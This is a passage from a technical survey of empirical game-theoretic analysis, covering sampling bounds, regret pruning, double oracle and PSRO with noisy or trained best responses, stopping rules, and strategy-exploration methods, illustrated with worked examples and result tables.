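With ε = Δ/2 and c = 2M, this is the same number of matches as in the infinite-α bound, but it requires no minimum gap between payoffs. Suppose policy A wins 50.1% of its games against policy B. At infinite α, A has all the mass, and noise that reverses the comparison moves it all to B. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who wrongly chooses B loses only 0.002 per match on average.

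Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible. Bennett's inequality takes the variance v into account and requires

T ≥ 2 ln(2|I|/δ) (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

For five players with three policies each and ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 8,600 matches per joint strategy. Bennett's inequality gives 1,150 if the payoff variance v is 0.1, which for payoffs of 1 and −1 means that one side wins about 97% of the time. When policies are evenly matched, the variance is 1 and Bennett's inequality gives about 8,900 matches, so it saves nothing in close contests.

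Experimenters can also reduce the variance of the results. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain game in which each run took seven processor-hours and customer demand affected everyone's profits. Correcting each result for the demand in that run cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

Such bounds cover the worst case, so they can be far too pessimistic about a particular game. In a two-player auction with 20 samples per joint strategy, Wellman and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the estimated payoffs are within 5.63 of the true ones. The estimated equilibrium turned out to be within 0.01 of a true one. They also used bootstrapping, resampling the recorded results 50 times and recalculating what a player could gain by switching. The median gain was 0.16, and the 95% limit was 0.72. Bootstrapping has no general guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues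 warn that it can be too optimistic when results are skewed or include outliers.

### Regret pruning

A player's regret at a joint strategy is what the player could gain by switching. If the intervals show that any player's regret is positive, the joint strategy is not an equilibrium, and an experimenter who only wants equilibria without randomisation can stop sampling it. This rule is now called regret pruning. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues use it in an algorithm that plays matches in growing batches and prunes after each one. For equilibria with randomisation, they prune only strategies that do worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents play, and such strategies are rarer.

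In *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) found an error in the guarantee for a later version of this algorithm. In their counterexample, one player chooses between strategies worth 2 and 1, and the target precision is 0.2. The algorithm prunes the worse strategy early, when its estimate is a rough 1.45, and keeps sampling the better one until its estimate settles at 1.8. The estimates then differ by only 0.35, so the worse strategy counts as a 0.4-equilibrium. Under the guarantee, its true regret should be at most 0.8, but it is 1.

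Exact equilibria of the estimated game are still safe, because they never use a pruned entry's stale estimate in this way. To cover approximate equilibria, Mishra and colleagues prune somewhat later. Under one of their rules, which also covers randomised equilibria, a γ-equilibrium of the estimated game is at worst a (2ε + 1.5γ)-equilibrium of the true one. In random two-player zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, this rule used over 40% fewer matches at high precision than an algorithm that samples each payoff until its estimate is accurate enough. A rule for equilibria without randomisation saved more than 50%.

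### Noise inside a double oracle search

In double oracle, noise affects the stopping test as well as the payoffs. An oracle that compares many strategies by their noisy average payoffs and returns the best one tends to pick a strategy that was lucky, so that strategy's average overstates its true payoff.

Suppose Row has a single strategy and Column has 1,000. Row's true average payoff is 0 against 999 of them and −0.2 against the last, so the value of the game is −0.2. Each match gives Row 1 or −1, and Column's oracle plays 100 matches with each strategy, so the averages have a standard error of about 0.1. The lowest of 1,000 such averages is typically about −0.32. Column's best strategy has the lowest average only about 12% of the time.

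In the other 88% of cases, Column adds one of the ordinary strategies. If the next round reuses the stored averages, the oracle finds nothing lower, so L and U are both about −0.32. The estimated gap is zero, but U is not a valid upper bound because it is below the game's true value of −0.2. Column could still gain 0.2 by switching. Rescanning the same data would not reveal the error.

One solution is to make the stored averages accurate enough for any choice the search might make. If all the entries are within ε of the truth, then every average against a mixture is too, since it is a weighted average of entries. U and L are each off by at most ε, so

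true gap ≤ estimated gap + 2ε.

For two players with 1,000 strategies each, the guarantee must cover a million entries. Keeping the error in the gap within 0.12 requires estimating each entry to within ε = 0.06, which takes about 9,700 matches per entry. If the search ends with 30 strategies per player and has evaluated 59,100 entries, it needs about 575 million matches. Filling the whole table to the same precision would take 9.7 billion.

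The alternative is to run the search with fewer matches, fix its final mixtures p and q, and test them on fresh matches. Each of Row's 1,000 strategies plays T new matches against opponents drawn at random from q, and each of Column's strategies plays T new matches against opponents drawn at random from p. Drawing opponents at random avoids measuring every pairing separately.

Let Û be the highest of Row's new averages. Which strategy is truly best against q was settled before the new matches began. U can exceed Û + r only if that particular strategy's average falls short of its true payoff by more than r. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability to e^(−Tr²/2). The same applies to Column, so with 95% confidence

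true gap ≤ (Û − L̂) + 2r, where r = √(2 ln 40 / T), or about 2.7/√T.

The number of strategies does not appear in r, but it affects the result through Û, because the highest of many averages is likely to be too high. This error is safe because it makes the gap look larger than it is. If all 1,000 strategies really earn the same, Û is too high by about 3.2/√T on average, and L̂ is too low by the same amount. With T = 10,000, these two errors add 0.065 to the bound and r adds 0.054, so the bound is about 0.12 even though the true gap is zero. The test takes 20 million matches, compared with 575 million for the first method. Bringing the bound down to 0.02 takes about 710 million.

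Fresh matches test a solution without improving it. If the test fails and the search resumes, the next test needs new matches, and the error probabilities of all the tests must total at most 5%. For example, the experimenter can allow test number t an error probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), because these probabilities never add up to more than 0.05.

### Reusing matches in a growing pool

A third option is to reuse the old matches with intervals that remain valid however the experimenter decides what to sample and when to stop. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, do this for searches in which the pool of attacker and defender strategies grows each round. An ordinary 95% interval holds for a number of matches fixed in advance. Someone who checks it after every match will eventually see it fail. For results with noise of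 size σ, pools of n_D and n_A strategies and T matches per entry, their wider interval extends

ζ = σ √(2 (ln(4 n_D n_A/δ) + ln log₂(2T)) / T)

on each side of the average. The extra double logarithm pays for the repeated checking, and it grows very slowly.

Lanier and colleagues also prove that an error in a payoff entry matters only in proportion to how often the opponent's equilibrium mixture plays the strategy for that entry. An entry can therefore be badly wrong without affecting the result if the opponent never plays that strategy. If the final mixtures use s_D and s_A strategies, playing n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A entries is enough. With 1,000 strategies per player and 30 in each mixture, that is 59,100 entries, the same as in the double oracle scans. Their certificate assumes that every unplayed entry of a player's own payoffs holds the highest possible payoff, so it can't underestimate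 what the player might gain by switching.

Lanier and colleagues' sampling method trains a model on all earlier results to predict the unplayed entries. It spends most of its matches on entries where the prediction is uncertain and the equilibrium is likely to depend on it. In one synthetic game, with pools growing to 14 strategies per player, it reached an exploitability of 0.024 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, counting the larger of the two players' gains, not their sum. Playing every entry took three times as many simulations and gave 0.036, though the difference in exploitability could be chance. In a military allocation game called Colonel Blotto, playing every entry did better, with an exploitability of 0.045 against 0.082. Equilibria in that game use 12 of each player's 21 strategies, so 82% of the entries involve at least one equilibrium strategy and few can be skipped.

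These exploitabilities come from comparing the results with the known true games, and the certificate would have been much weaker. With 21 strategies per player, noise of 0.1 and four simulations per entry, ζ is about 0.24 at 95% confidence. The certificate adds 2ζ, which is almost half the payoff range. Reducing that addition to 0.05 would take about 400 simulations per entry.

Regret pruning did not help at these budgets. In fixed pools of 21 strategies, the version for randomised equilibria pruned nothing until the budget reached about 100 times what was needed to evaluate every entry once, and even then it pruned only 0.5% of the payoffs in one game and 6.1% in Blotto. At that budget, however, this version was about as accurate as the model-based method. Mishra and colleagues' savings of 40% or more came from high-precision runs, where the intervals were narrow enough to rule out joint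 strategies.

Under all the bounds so far, halving the error takes four times as many matches. For two-player zero-sum games, *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound on the number of matches that grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, where ε limits the bias of the estimated equilibrium. The algorithm first uses linear programs on the noisy data to identify which strategies an equilibrium uses, then solves for the probabilities on those strategies. The bound also grows as certain game-dependent constants shrink, and these can be small enough to outweigh the gain. It is proportional to the number of entries in the full table, so it does not by itself combine with the savings of a double oracle search.

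## What remains of the guarantee when best responses are trained?

The double oracle bounds hold only if each oracle returns a true best response. An experimenter who compares a fixed list of policies can find a true best response by scanning the list. Someone who wants a strategy that holds up against every possible policy has to train the best responses, and training can miss the best policy without any visible sign of failure. Playing more matches makes the entries of the payoff table more accurate, but it can't uncover a strategy that the search has never tried.

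### A fixed list and an open policy space

If the strategies are the policies on a list, scanning the whole list is an exact oracle, apart from match noise. The usual guarantee applies, but only to the game restricted to that list. Suppose the list contains rock and the two weak strategies A and B from the earlier example, which both lose to rock. A double oracle search ends with both players on rock and a gap of zero. In the full game, each player could gain 1 by switching to paper, which beats rock every time but is not on the list, so the exploitability is 2.

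An open policy space is too large to scan. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies a game in which attackers try to reach flags on a map and defenders try to intercept them. The payoff is the expected number of captures. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker, but the defending side decides in advance which parts of the map each defender can see. Hiding an attacker from a defender changes where the rule sends that defender. With two defenders and 200 locations, there are up to 2^400 (about 10^120) ways to choose what they see. The attackers have only three movement rules, so only their side of the game can be scanned.

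### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning, which improves a neural network by trial and error. Their method, PSRO, starts with one policy per player that moves at random. Muller and colleagues, who later combined it with α-Rank, divide each round into three phases:

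1. Complete the payoff table by playing the missing matches among the policies found so far.
2. Solve the restricted game, using the meta-solver to choose a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Expand the restricted sets by training a new policy for each player against the other players' mixtures.

In the third phase, the program draws a policy for each opponent at the start of every training game and updates only the learner's policy. Because the opponents' mixtures stay fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The learner doesn't know which policies the program drew, so it may need to remember earlier moves to infer them.

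Double oracle is the special case of PSRO in which there are two players, the mixture is an equilibrium and the best responses are exact. The payoff table in PSRO can become very large. After 20 rounds with one new policy per player, five players have 21^5, or about 4.1 million, joint strategies. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also describe a parallel version without a table. The experimenter chooses a number of levels instead of using a stopping test, and the program trains one policy per player and level, all at the same time, against slightly outdated copies of the other players' policies. For n players and K levels, storage grows with n²K² instead of K^n.

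According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with an equilibrium meta-solver still eventually reaches an equilibrium of a finite game, provided that the oracle always has some chance of finding a better reply when one exists. This gives no rule for when to stop. As with restarts, repeated failures are only weak evidence that no better reply exists. If training finds a better reply in 5% of runs, 20 runs will all fail 36% of the time.

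### How oracle errors widen the gap

Suppose that Row's trained policy earns Û against q, while a true best response would earn U. Column's trained policy holds Row to L̂ against p, while a true best response would hold Row to L. No policy can do better than a true best response, so Û ≤ U and L̂ ≥ L. If Row's oracle falls short by at most e1 and Column's by at most e2, then also U ≤ Û + e1 and L ≥ L̂ − e2. Together these give

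Û − L̂ ≤ U − L ≤ (Û − L̂) + e1 + e2.

With exact payoffs, the true gap is therefore at least the measured gap and exceeds it by at most e1 + e2. If the measured gap is 0.02 and each oracle may fall short by 0.05, the true gap is at most 0.12. The value of the game lies between L̂ − e2 and Û + e1, but it may lie outside the range from L̂ to Û. The same argument works for exploitability with any number of players, with one error term for each player. With five players and errors of up to 0.05 each, the errors total at most 0.25.

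If e1 and e2 are unknown, only the first inequality is usable, and the measured gap is a lower bound on exploitability. A large measured gap therefore proves that the solution is poor, but a small one can mean either that the solution is good or that training failed. For example, if both players have only rock and neither training run discovers paper, the measured gap is 0 and the true gap is 2. The survey calls the result of such a search a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

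A training run can return a policy that earns less than the player's current mixture. The experimenter can then use the restricted value w in place of Û, because the mixture is a reply that earns w. This keeps the measured gap from becoming negative, but it doesn't improve the oracle.

### Stopping when the value hardly changes

Measuring the gap well takes a lot of training, so some programs instead stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than a threshold from one round to the next. Frost and colleagues describe this test as more common than waiting until both oracles return strategies already in the restricted game. The algorithm in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* stops based on the gap, and the bigger-number game from that paper shows why the choice of stopping rule matters.

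In that game, the bigger number wins, and a lead of exactly one wins double. If both players start from 0, they have the same numbers to choose from in every round, so the restricted value is always 0. The value test therefore passes in round two, the earliest it can, although each player could still gain 2. With numbers up to 1,023, the search would have needed another 1,022 rounds to reach the equilibrium.

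The value test is just as uninformative in any symmetric two-player zero-sum game in which both players draw on one shared pool of policies. Neither player has an advantage, so the restricted value is 0 however good or bad the pool is. In the example with rock, paper, scissors and two weak strategies, the value is 0 in all three rounds, while the gap is 2 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third. An algorithm using the value test would stop in round two and return paper.

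Even without symmetry, the value can stay constant while one side has a lot to gain. Frost and colleagues ran their search on a map with 12 locations, one attacker and one defender. At first the defender saw the whole map, the attacker used a rule that steers around defenders, and the value was one capture. The defence oracle found a restricted view that stopped this attacker. The attacker then switched to the shortest path to the flag, so the value stayed at 1. After further rounds it fell to 0.5 and finally to 0. A stopping test based on the value alone would have ended the search at 1, the worst possible result for the defence.

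Frost and colleagues avoided this because their search also continues whenever a new attacker rule enters the restricted game, as the shortest-path rule did here. But if both rules had been in the game from the start and the solver had still begun with the evasive one, no new rule would have entered, the value would have stayed at 1, and the search would have stopped. The defence could still have gained a whole capture by choosing a view that counters the shortest path.

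### Who looks for the better reply?

Many searches with trained oracles stop after a fixed number of rounds, which limits computation but doesn't test the solution. The evidence about the solution then depends on how researchers look for better replies to it. Three more systems from 2026 look for these replies in different ways.

In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) compute all players' best responses from one shared set of recorded games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each new policy as a program. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a language model, but their two players are a program that solves optimisation problems and a program that generates hard ones.

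| System | Oracle | Stopping rule | Measure of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared games, poker | planning with a model estimated from the recorded games | 100 rounds | exact best responses |
| Shared games, simulated moving agents | reinforcement learning on the recorded games | 50 rounds | best of three longer training runs per player |
| Policies as code | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without repeated refinement | 20 rounds | largest loss to a fixed list of opponents |
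| Solvers against problem generators | evolutionary program search with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 rounds | the search's own oracles |
| Capture the flag | scan for the attackers, reinforcement learning for the defence | value nearly unchanged and no new attacker rule | none; the study reports game values |

### Exact measurement in small games

Kuhn and Leduc poker are small enough for a program to find a true best response by searching the whole game tree, so Bighashdel and colleagues can check what their oracle misses by training on fewer games. Ordinary PSRO trains each player separately on 10,000 games per round, which comes to 2 million games for two players over 100 rounds. Training both players on the same recorded games halves the total.

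However, the records contain only the moves that the current mixtures make, and a better reply often depends on moves they rarely make. Exploitability stayed close to that of ordinary PSRO in Kuhn poker, where the records covered every situation, but it stalled at a higher level in Leduc poker. A measurement with the same oracle could have missed this, because it would have had the same gaps in its records.

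Exploration was the most effective remedy. While recording games, each player sometimes makes the move that its unfinished best response would make. In Leduc poker, this version came close to ordinary PSRO with half the training games. Also training each player separately in every tenth round, which by the same count takes 1.1 million games in all, matched ordinary PSRO's exploitability.

With exploration, the players train against altered versions of their opponents' mixtures. Bighashdel and colleagues state a theorem that, in two-player zero-sum games, if every oracle comes within ε of a best response to the altered mixtures, no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by switching strategy at the end. Here R is the payoff range and δ is the probability of exploring. Their best version used δ = 0.5, which makes the bound ε + R. No player can ever gain more than R, so the bound holds trivially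 for that version.

The theorem also fails for smaller δ in games with many moves. Its proof treats δ as a limit on how much a player's whole strategy changes, but the method explores with probability δ at every decision. Suppose Column chooses between "safe" and "risky" 20 times, and Row makes a hidden bet beforehand on whether Column will ever choose risky. Row earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. If Row currently bets on risky and Column always plays safe, Row earns 0 and could earn 1 by changing the bet.

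If both players choose randomly 10% of the time during training, which is the paper's exploration rate, Column chooses risky at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Row's best response in training is still to bet on risky, and Column's is still to play safe. Neither oracle finds anything new, so the search stops. Row could gain 1, although the theorem's bound is 0.2.

### Measuring with another training run

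No exact best response is available for the simulated moving agents, so Bighashdel and colleagues trained three new policies per player against the final mixture, for 100,000 games each, and kept the best one. That is six times the training that ordinary PSRO gives a player in one round. The extra training makes it less likely that a better reply was missed, but the result is still a lower estimate of what a player could gain by deviating.

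Ke and colleagues measure exploitability with the same kind of program search that produces the strategies. Each round's search also starts from the previous round's programs, so it may keep missing the same weakness. Measured exploitability generally fell over the eight rounds on all three of their problems: packing items into bins, finding short round trips and routing delivery vehicles. But good programs are harder to improve on than bad ones, so the measured figure can fall because the oracle finds less improvement, even if the true exploitability stays the same.

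Benchmarks from outside the search are better evidence that the solvers improved. On a hard set of bin-packing problems with the smallest items arriving first, Ke and colleagues' solvers exceeded the lower bound on the number of bins by 12.45%, compared with 40.02% for solvers from the same program search with a fixed source of training problems. These results don't show how badly the solvers could do on the worst problems that another generator could produce.

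### Measuring against a list of opponents

Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures against opponents that took no part in the search. For rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, they used 43 hand-written programs, most of them from past competitions. For Leduc poker over 100 hands, they used a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and a player that folds whenever possible. The table gives the average loss to whichever opponent did best.

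| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, 1,000 throws | Leduc poker, 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Language model, up to ten refinements | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| Language model with evolutionary search (AlphaEvolve) | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 423.2 | 58.4 |

In these tests, losses were smaller when the oracle was stronger, although the difference between 25.2 and 31.6 is within the variation between runs. The figures are again lower estimates, because a policy outside the list might win more. For example, a program that always played the same random-looking sequence of 1,000 throws would roughly break even against many of the competition programs but lose every throw to a player who knew the sequence.

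In Leduc poker, the near-equilibrium strategy won more than any other opponent. It is still a weak test of a policy, because it doesn't adapt to the policy's mistakes. Rock, for example, breaks even against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors but always loses to paper. Similarly, a poker policy could lose only 4.4 to an equilibrium player and far more to an opponent trained against it.

Another limitation of the version with up to ten refinements is that it refines a new policy only while that policy loses to the current mixture, so it accepts one that merely breaks even. A much better reply may exist, so failing to find one is poor evidence that the mixture is hard to beat.

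### Using the limits of the payoffs

In capture the flag, the gap can still have a firm upper bound when the defence oracle is trained. The scan gives the attackers' exact best response, apart from errors in the simulated payoffs. When the search stops, no attacker rule does better than the current attacker mixture, so U equals the restricted value w. The defence oracle may have missed a better view, but captures can't fall below zero, so L is at least 0 and the gap is at most w. If w is 0, the solution is an exact equilibrium of the game with these three attacker rules.

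Frost and colleagues reached this result in one game with 200 locations and two attackers, where a defence that could see the whole map conceded two captures. In other games the bound was looser. The table gives averages over ten random starting positions.

| Map and defence rule | Captures when the defenders see everything | Final value, and upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 locations, chase the nearest attacker | 0.80 | 0.50 |
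| 100 locations, patrol near the flags | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 locations, patrol near the flags | 1.40 | 0.65 |

Against the three attacker rules, the defence concedes on average no more than the final value, even if its own oracle is poor. Each player's guarantee depends on how well the search finds the opponent's best replies. On the smaller map, the two defence rules ended with the same value in nine of the ten starting positions. Frost and colleagues take this as a sign that the search reached at least a local minimum. However, both runs used the same training method and could have missed the same views.

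The defence's guarantee covers only the attackers on the list. In the game with 200 locations, each new attacker rule received the largest weight in the attackers' mixture when it entered, and Frost and colleagues suggest that the defence had specialised against the earlier rules. A fourth rule could therefore bring back the captures that the search had eliminated.

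## Which strategies should be added first to get an accurate answer sooner?

When a search stops after a fixed number of rounds, the quality of its answer depends on which strategies it has already added to the restricted sets. Researchers in empirical game theory call choosing which strategy to add next the strategy exploration problem, and they study it mainly in two-player zero-sum games.

### A new strategy can make the solution worse

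Adding strategies doesn't always make the restricted equilibrium harder to exploit. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a three-strategy counterexample in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. The exploitabilities they report fit a symmetric game in which B beats A for 1 point, C beats B for 2 points, and A and C draw. Both players start with A.

| Round | Restricted set | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
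|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2 | A | 2 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 4 | A 2/3, B 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

In round two, both players switch to B because it beats A. C is not yet in the restricted game and wins 2 points against B, so each player could gain 2 by switching to C, and the exploitability doubles from 2 to 4. If C won 100 points against B, the exploitability would rise from 2 to 200.

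An experimenter who keeps the best bounds from all rounds, as McMahan's thesis does, can return to A after round two and limit the exploitability to 2. A mixture of two thirds A and one third B lowers it to 1.33, because B and C each earn 2/3 against the mixture and A earns less. Even if C won 100 points against B, the best mixture of A and B would have an exploitability of 1.98, still slightly better than A alone.

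### Judging the mixture and judging the set

In the example, the exploitability of the mixture in use measures how much a player could lose by playing it now. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the restricted set can reach, so it measures how good an answer the set could support. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) recommends the second measure for comparing searches and calls the mixtures that achieve it the minimum-regret constrained profile. Population exploitability never rises as the set grows, because every old mixture remains available, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game.

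In a two-player zero-sum game with a fixed list of policies, population exploitability can be computed without extra matches if the oracles evaluate the whole list against every restricted strategy. Those payoffs are all a linear program needs to find the least exploitable mixture. With trained oracles, the calculation takes a lot of computation because each candidate mixture needs its own best response. With more players or general-sum payoffs, finding the best mixture is also a non-convex problem, so a method that improves the mixture step by step can stop at one that isn't the best.

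Researchers have often judged each method by the exploitability of the mixture it computes. Wang and colleagues show how this can mislead. In their symmetric game, strategy E wins 0.1 against D and 2 against F, and F wins 3 against D, so both players choose E in equilibrium. They compare double oracle with fictitious play, starting both from D. Fictitious play responds to an equal mixture of all the strategies it has found, counting repeats.

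| Round | Double oracle: restricted set | Exploitability in use | Lowest possible | Fictitious play: restricted set | Exploitability in use | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 6 | 6 | D | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | D, F | 4 | 2.45 | D, F | 3 | 2.45 |
| 3 | D, E, F | 0 | 0 | D, F | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| 4 | D, E, F | 0 | 0 | D, E, F | 2.05 | 0 |

In round two, fictitious play looks better, 3 against 4, although both searches have found the same two strategies. In round three, fictitious play seems to improve without finding a new strategy. In round four, its restricted set contains the equilibrium, but its equal mixture is still easy to exploit.

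Wang and colleagues recommend using the same rule to compute the final mixture for every method. In Leduc poker, they compared double oracle with projected replicator dynamics, which keeps a minimum probability on every strategy in the set. Projected replicator dynamics seemed far better when judged by its own mixture. There was little difference when they computed restricted equilibria for both searches. When they used projected replicator dynamics to evaluate both, the search that used it was ahead in the later rounds, but by less than in the original comparison.

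### Responding to the least exploitable mixture

Anytime double oracle, by McAleer and colleagues, uses the least exploitable mixture during the search itself. For each player, it solves a game in which only that player is limited to the restricted set. It then adds a best response to each player's mixture, preferring a new strategy if several tie. In the three-strategy example, B and C tie as best responses to the mixture of A and B, so the search adds C.

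Exploitability can't rise between rounds, because the method picks the best mixture each time from a set that contains all the earlier ones. When neither player has a new best response, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The worst-case bound on the number of rounds is still the number of strategies, so the method makes early stopping safer but doesn't guarantee a good answer early.

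Large games cannot be solved with an unrestricted opponent, so McAleer and colleagues also describe Anytime PSRO, which trains the opponent's best response while adjusting the restricted player's mixture. After a few training steps, it shifts probability towards the strategies that do well against the current opponent, then continues training the opponent against the new mixture. If the opponent's response were exact at every update and each restricted game were solved to within ε, exploitability would rise by at most 2ε per round. This guarantee does not hold with trained responses. In their experiments, Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO and tended not to get worse between rounds.

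Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found in tests that the least exploitable mixture was not the best one to respond to when exploring for new strategies. They explain that this mixture may barely change from round to round, so the search may keep finding similar strategies.

### Stopping the solver early

Wang and Wellman's method solves the restricted game only approximately. It starts from an equal mixture and applies replicator dynamics, which repeatedly raises the probability of strategies that earn more than the player's current average. It stops when the total that the two players could gain by switching strategies within the restricted game falls below a threshold. Stopping before reaching an exact solution is a form of regularisation, which means deliberately limiting how closely a method fits its data.

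In round two of the three-strategy example, replicator dynamics starts from half A and half B and moves towards B. When the share of A is a, each player could gain a by switching to B. With a threshold of 0.5, the updates stop when a is about 0.25. C earns 1.5 against this mixture, so the exploitability in the full game is 3, compared with 4 for the exact restricted equilibrium. A threshold slightly above 1 would stop the updates at the start, where the exploitability is 2.

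In two-player Leduc poker, this method reached low exploitability much faster than double oracle, fictitious play or projected replicator dynamics. It beat double oracle at every threshold Wang and Wellman tried, and worked best with thresholds in the middle of the range. The rough solutions were less exploitable in the full game than the exact equilibria of the restricted game, and they think this helps explain why the rough solutions are better targets. But low exploitability does not fully explain it, because they found that the least exploitable mixture was not the best target.

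The benefit also appeared outside two-player zero-sum games. In a bargaining game, Wang and Wellman built restricted sets with several methods and computed five solutions on each, including an equilibrium and two kinds of coarse correlated equilibrium. The sets from regularised search gave higher total payoffs for all five. Searches that responded directly to a coarse correlated equilibrium did not produce the best sets for computing one.

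With three players, each round also leaves many new matches to play. Wang and Wellman reduce the number by running a small double oracle search inside the restricted game. The search starts with each player's newest strategy, then repeatedly solves that smaller game and adds the most profitable deviations until none remain. After 50 rounds of three-player Leduc poker, the program had evaluated 112,290 of the 125,000 joint strategies. Skipping the rest saved about 12.7 million games, or 10%, at 1,000 games per joint strategy.

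### Learning while the set grows

Online Double Oracle removes the separate solving step. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, combine the search with multiplicative weights, a learning rule that gives each strategy a weight and plays it in proportion to that weight. After each round, the rule multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(ηu), where u is what the strategy would have earned against the opponent's mixture and η is the learning rate. Each round works as follows:

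1. Both players play their current mixtures and update their weights.
2. Each player's oracle finds a best response to the opponent's average mixture since that player's own restricted set last changed.
3. If the response is new, the player adds it, makes all weights equal again and starts a new average.

The result is each player's average mixture over all T rounds. If the players end with k₁ and k₂ strategies and payoffs span a range of 1, Dinh and colleagues prove that the error is at most

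√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T).

With k = 30 strategies per player, Online Double Oracle's bound is about 20,400 rounds for an error of 0.1. For multiplicative weights on a full list of 1,000 strategies per player, the bound is only about 1,400 rounds, but that method needs the whole table of a million entries. Online Double Oracle uses far fewer entries. At k = 30, it has the lower bound on rounds only when the full game has more than about 10^44 strategies per player, as some games with many moves do.

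The bound contains k, which is unknown until the search ends. Dinh and colleagues say that k grows linearly with the number of strategies in the equilibrium, but their evidence comes from random games, and they leave a theoretical limit on k to future work. The bigger-number game shows that no such limit can hold in general. If both players mix the numbers from 0 to j equally, j + 1 earns the most, because it beats all of them and wins double against j. Online Double Oracle adds this number and makes the weights equal again, so it goes through all 1,024 numbers although the equilibrium uses only one.

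The algorithm above also requires a best response in every round, which takes too long if each one needs hours of training. A variant adds a new strategy only when its total advantage since the last reset exceeds a threshold that grows with the square root of the elapsed rounds. This adds (√k₁ + √k₂)/√T to the error bound.

### Weights from the past

Making all the weights equal when a strategy is added discards what the player has learned about the old strategies. The algorithm in *Virtual Double Oracle* keeps this information and gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so the new strategy's total payoff over the τ earlier rounds is τ times its payoff ū against the opponent's average mixture, and its weight is e^(ητū). The program therefore doesn't need to replay those rounds.

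Suppose two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one receives weight 3. The player then uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the old strategies keep their two-to-one ratio. Online Double Oracle would instead give all three a probability of 1/3. With the learning rate of 1/11 that the paper uses in its experiments, weights of 2, 1 and 3 correspond to average payoffs of about 0.076, 0 and 0.121 over 100 rounds.

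The paper measures the effect of adding a strategy by its insertion cost, the logarithm of the ratio of total weight after the addition to total weight before it. In this example, the insertion cost is ln(6/3), or 0.69. It becomes large when the new strategy takes almost all the probability. After 1,000 rounds with the same average payoffs, the weights would be 1,024, 1 and 59,049, so the new strategy would have 98% of the probability and the insertion cost would be 4.1.

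Virtual Double Oracle's error is at most 2√(2ck/T) for payoffs between −1 and 1 if, for each player, the total insertion cost plus the logarithm of the initial number of strategies is at most ck. For the same payoff range and k strategies for each player, Online Double Oracle's bound is 2√(2k ln k/T), so Virtual Double Oracle has the better bound when c is smaller than ln k, which is 3.4 for k = 30. The largest measured values of c were 0.7 in Kuhn poker, 1.0 in Leduc poker and between 2.8 and 4.0 in random matrix games. These measurements support the assumed limit of ck for the tested games and learning rate, but the theorem requires the limit to hold at the learning rate used in the bound.

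The new bound also covers only the strategies that the search has discovered. Exploitability in the full game is larger by whatever more the players could gain from undiscovered strategies. Measuring this difference requires computing a best response in the full game, as in the gap test.

A discounted version of the algorithm reduces the concentration on newly added strategies by dividing the exponent of every historical weight by a number β. With β = 10, the weights after 1,000 rounds in the example would again be 2, 1 and 3. A β of 1 gives the full historical weights, and an infinite β gives equal weights.

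### Fast updates against exact solutions

*Virtual Double Oracle* includes experiments on small poker games, Liar's Dice, the bidding card game Goofspiel and Colonel Blotto. The table shows half the exploitability, as a share of the largest payoff, after 200 best responses per player. In the rows with random moves, the oracle replaced 10% of the best response's decisions with random legal moves. The researchers chose the discount for each game after seeing which one did best, so the results in the discount column are optimistic.

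| Game | Equal weights after each addition | Full historical weights | Best discount | Double oracle with exact solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, random moves | 0.0218 | 0.0307 | 0.0166 | not run |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random moves | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 | not run |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.0086 | about 0 |
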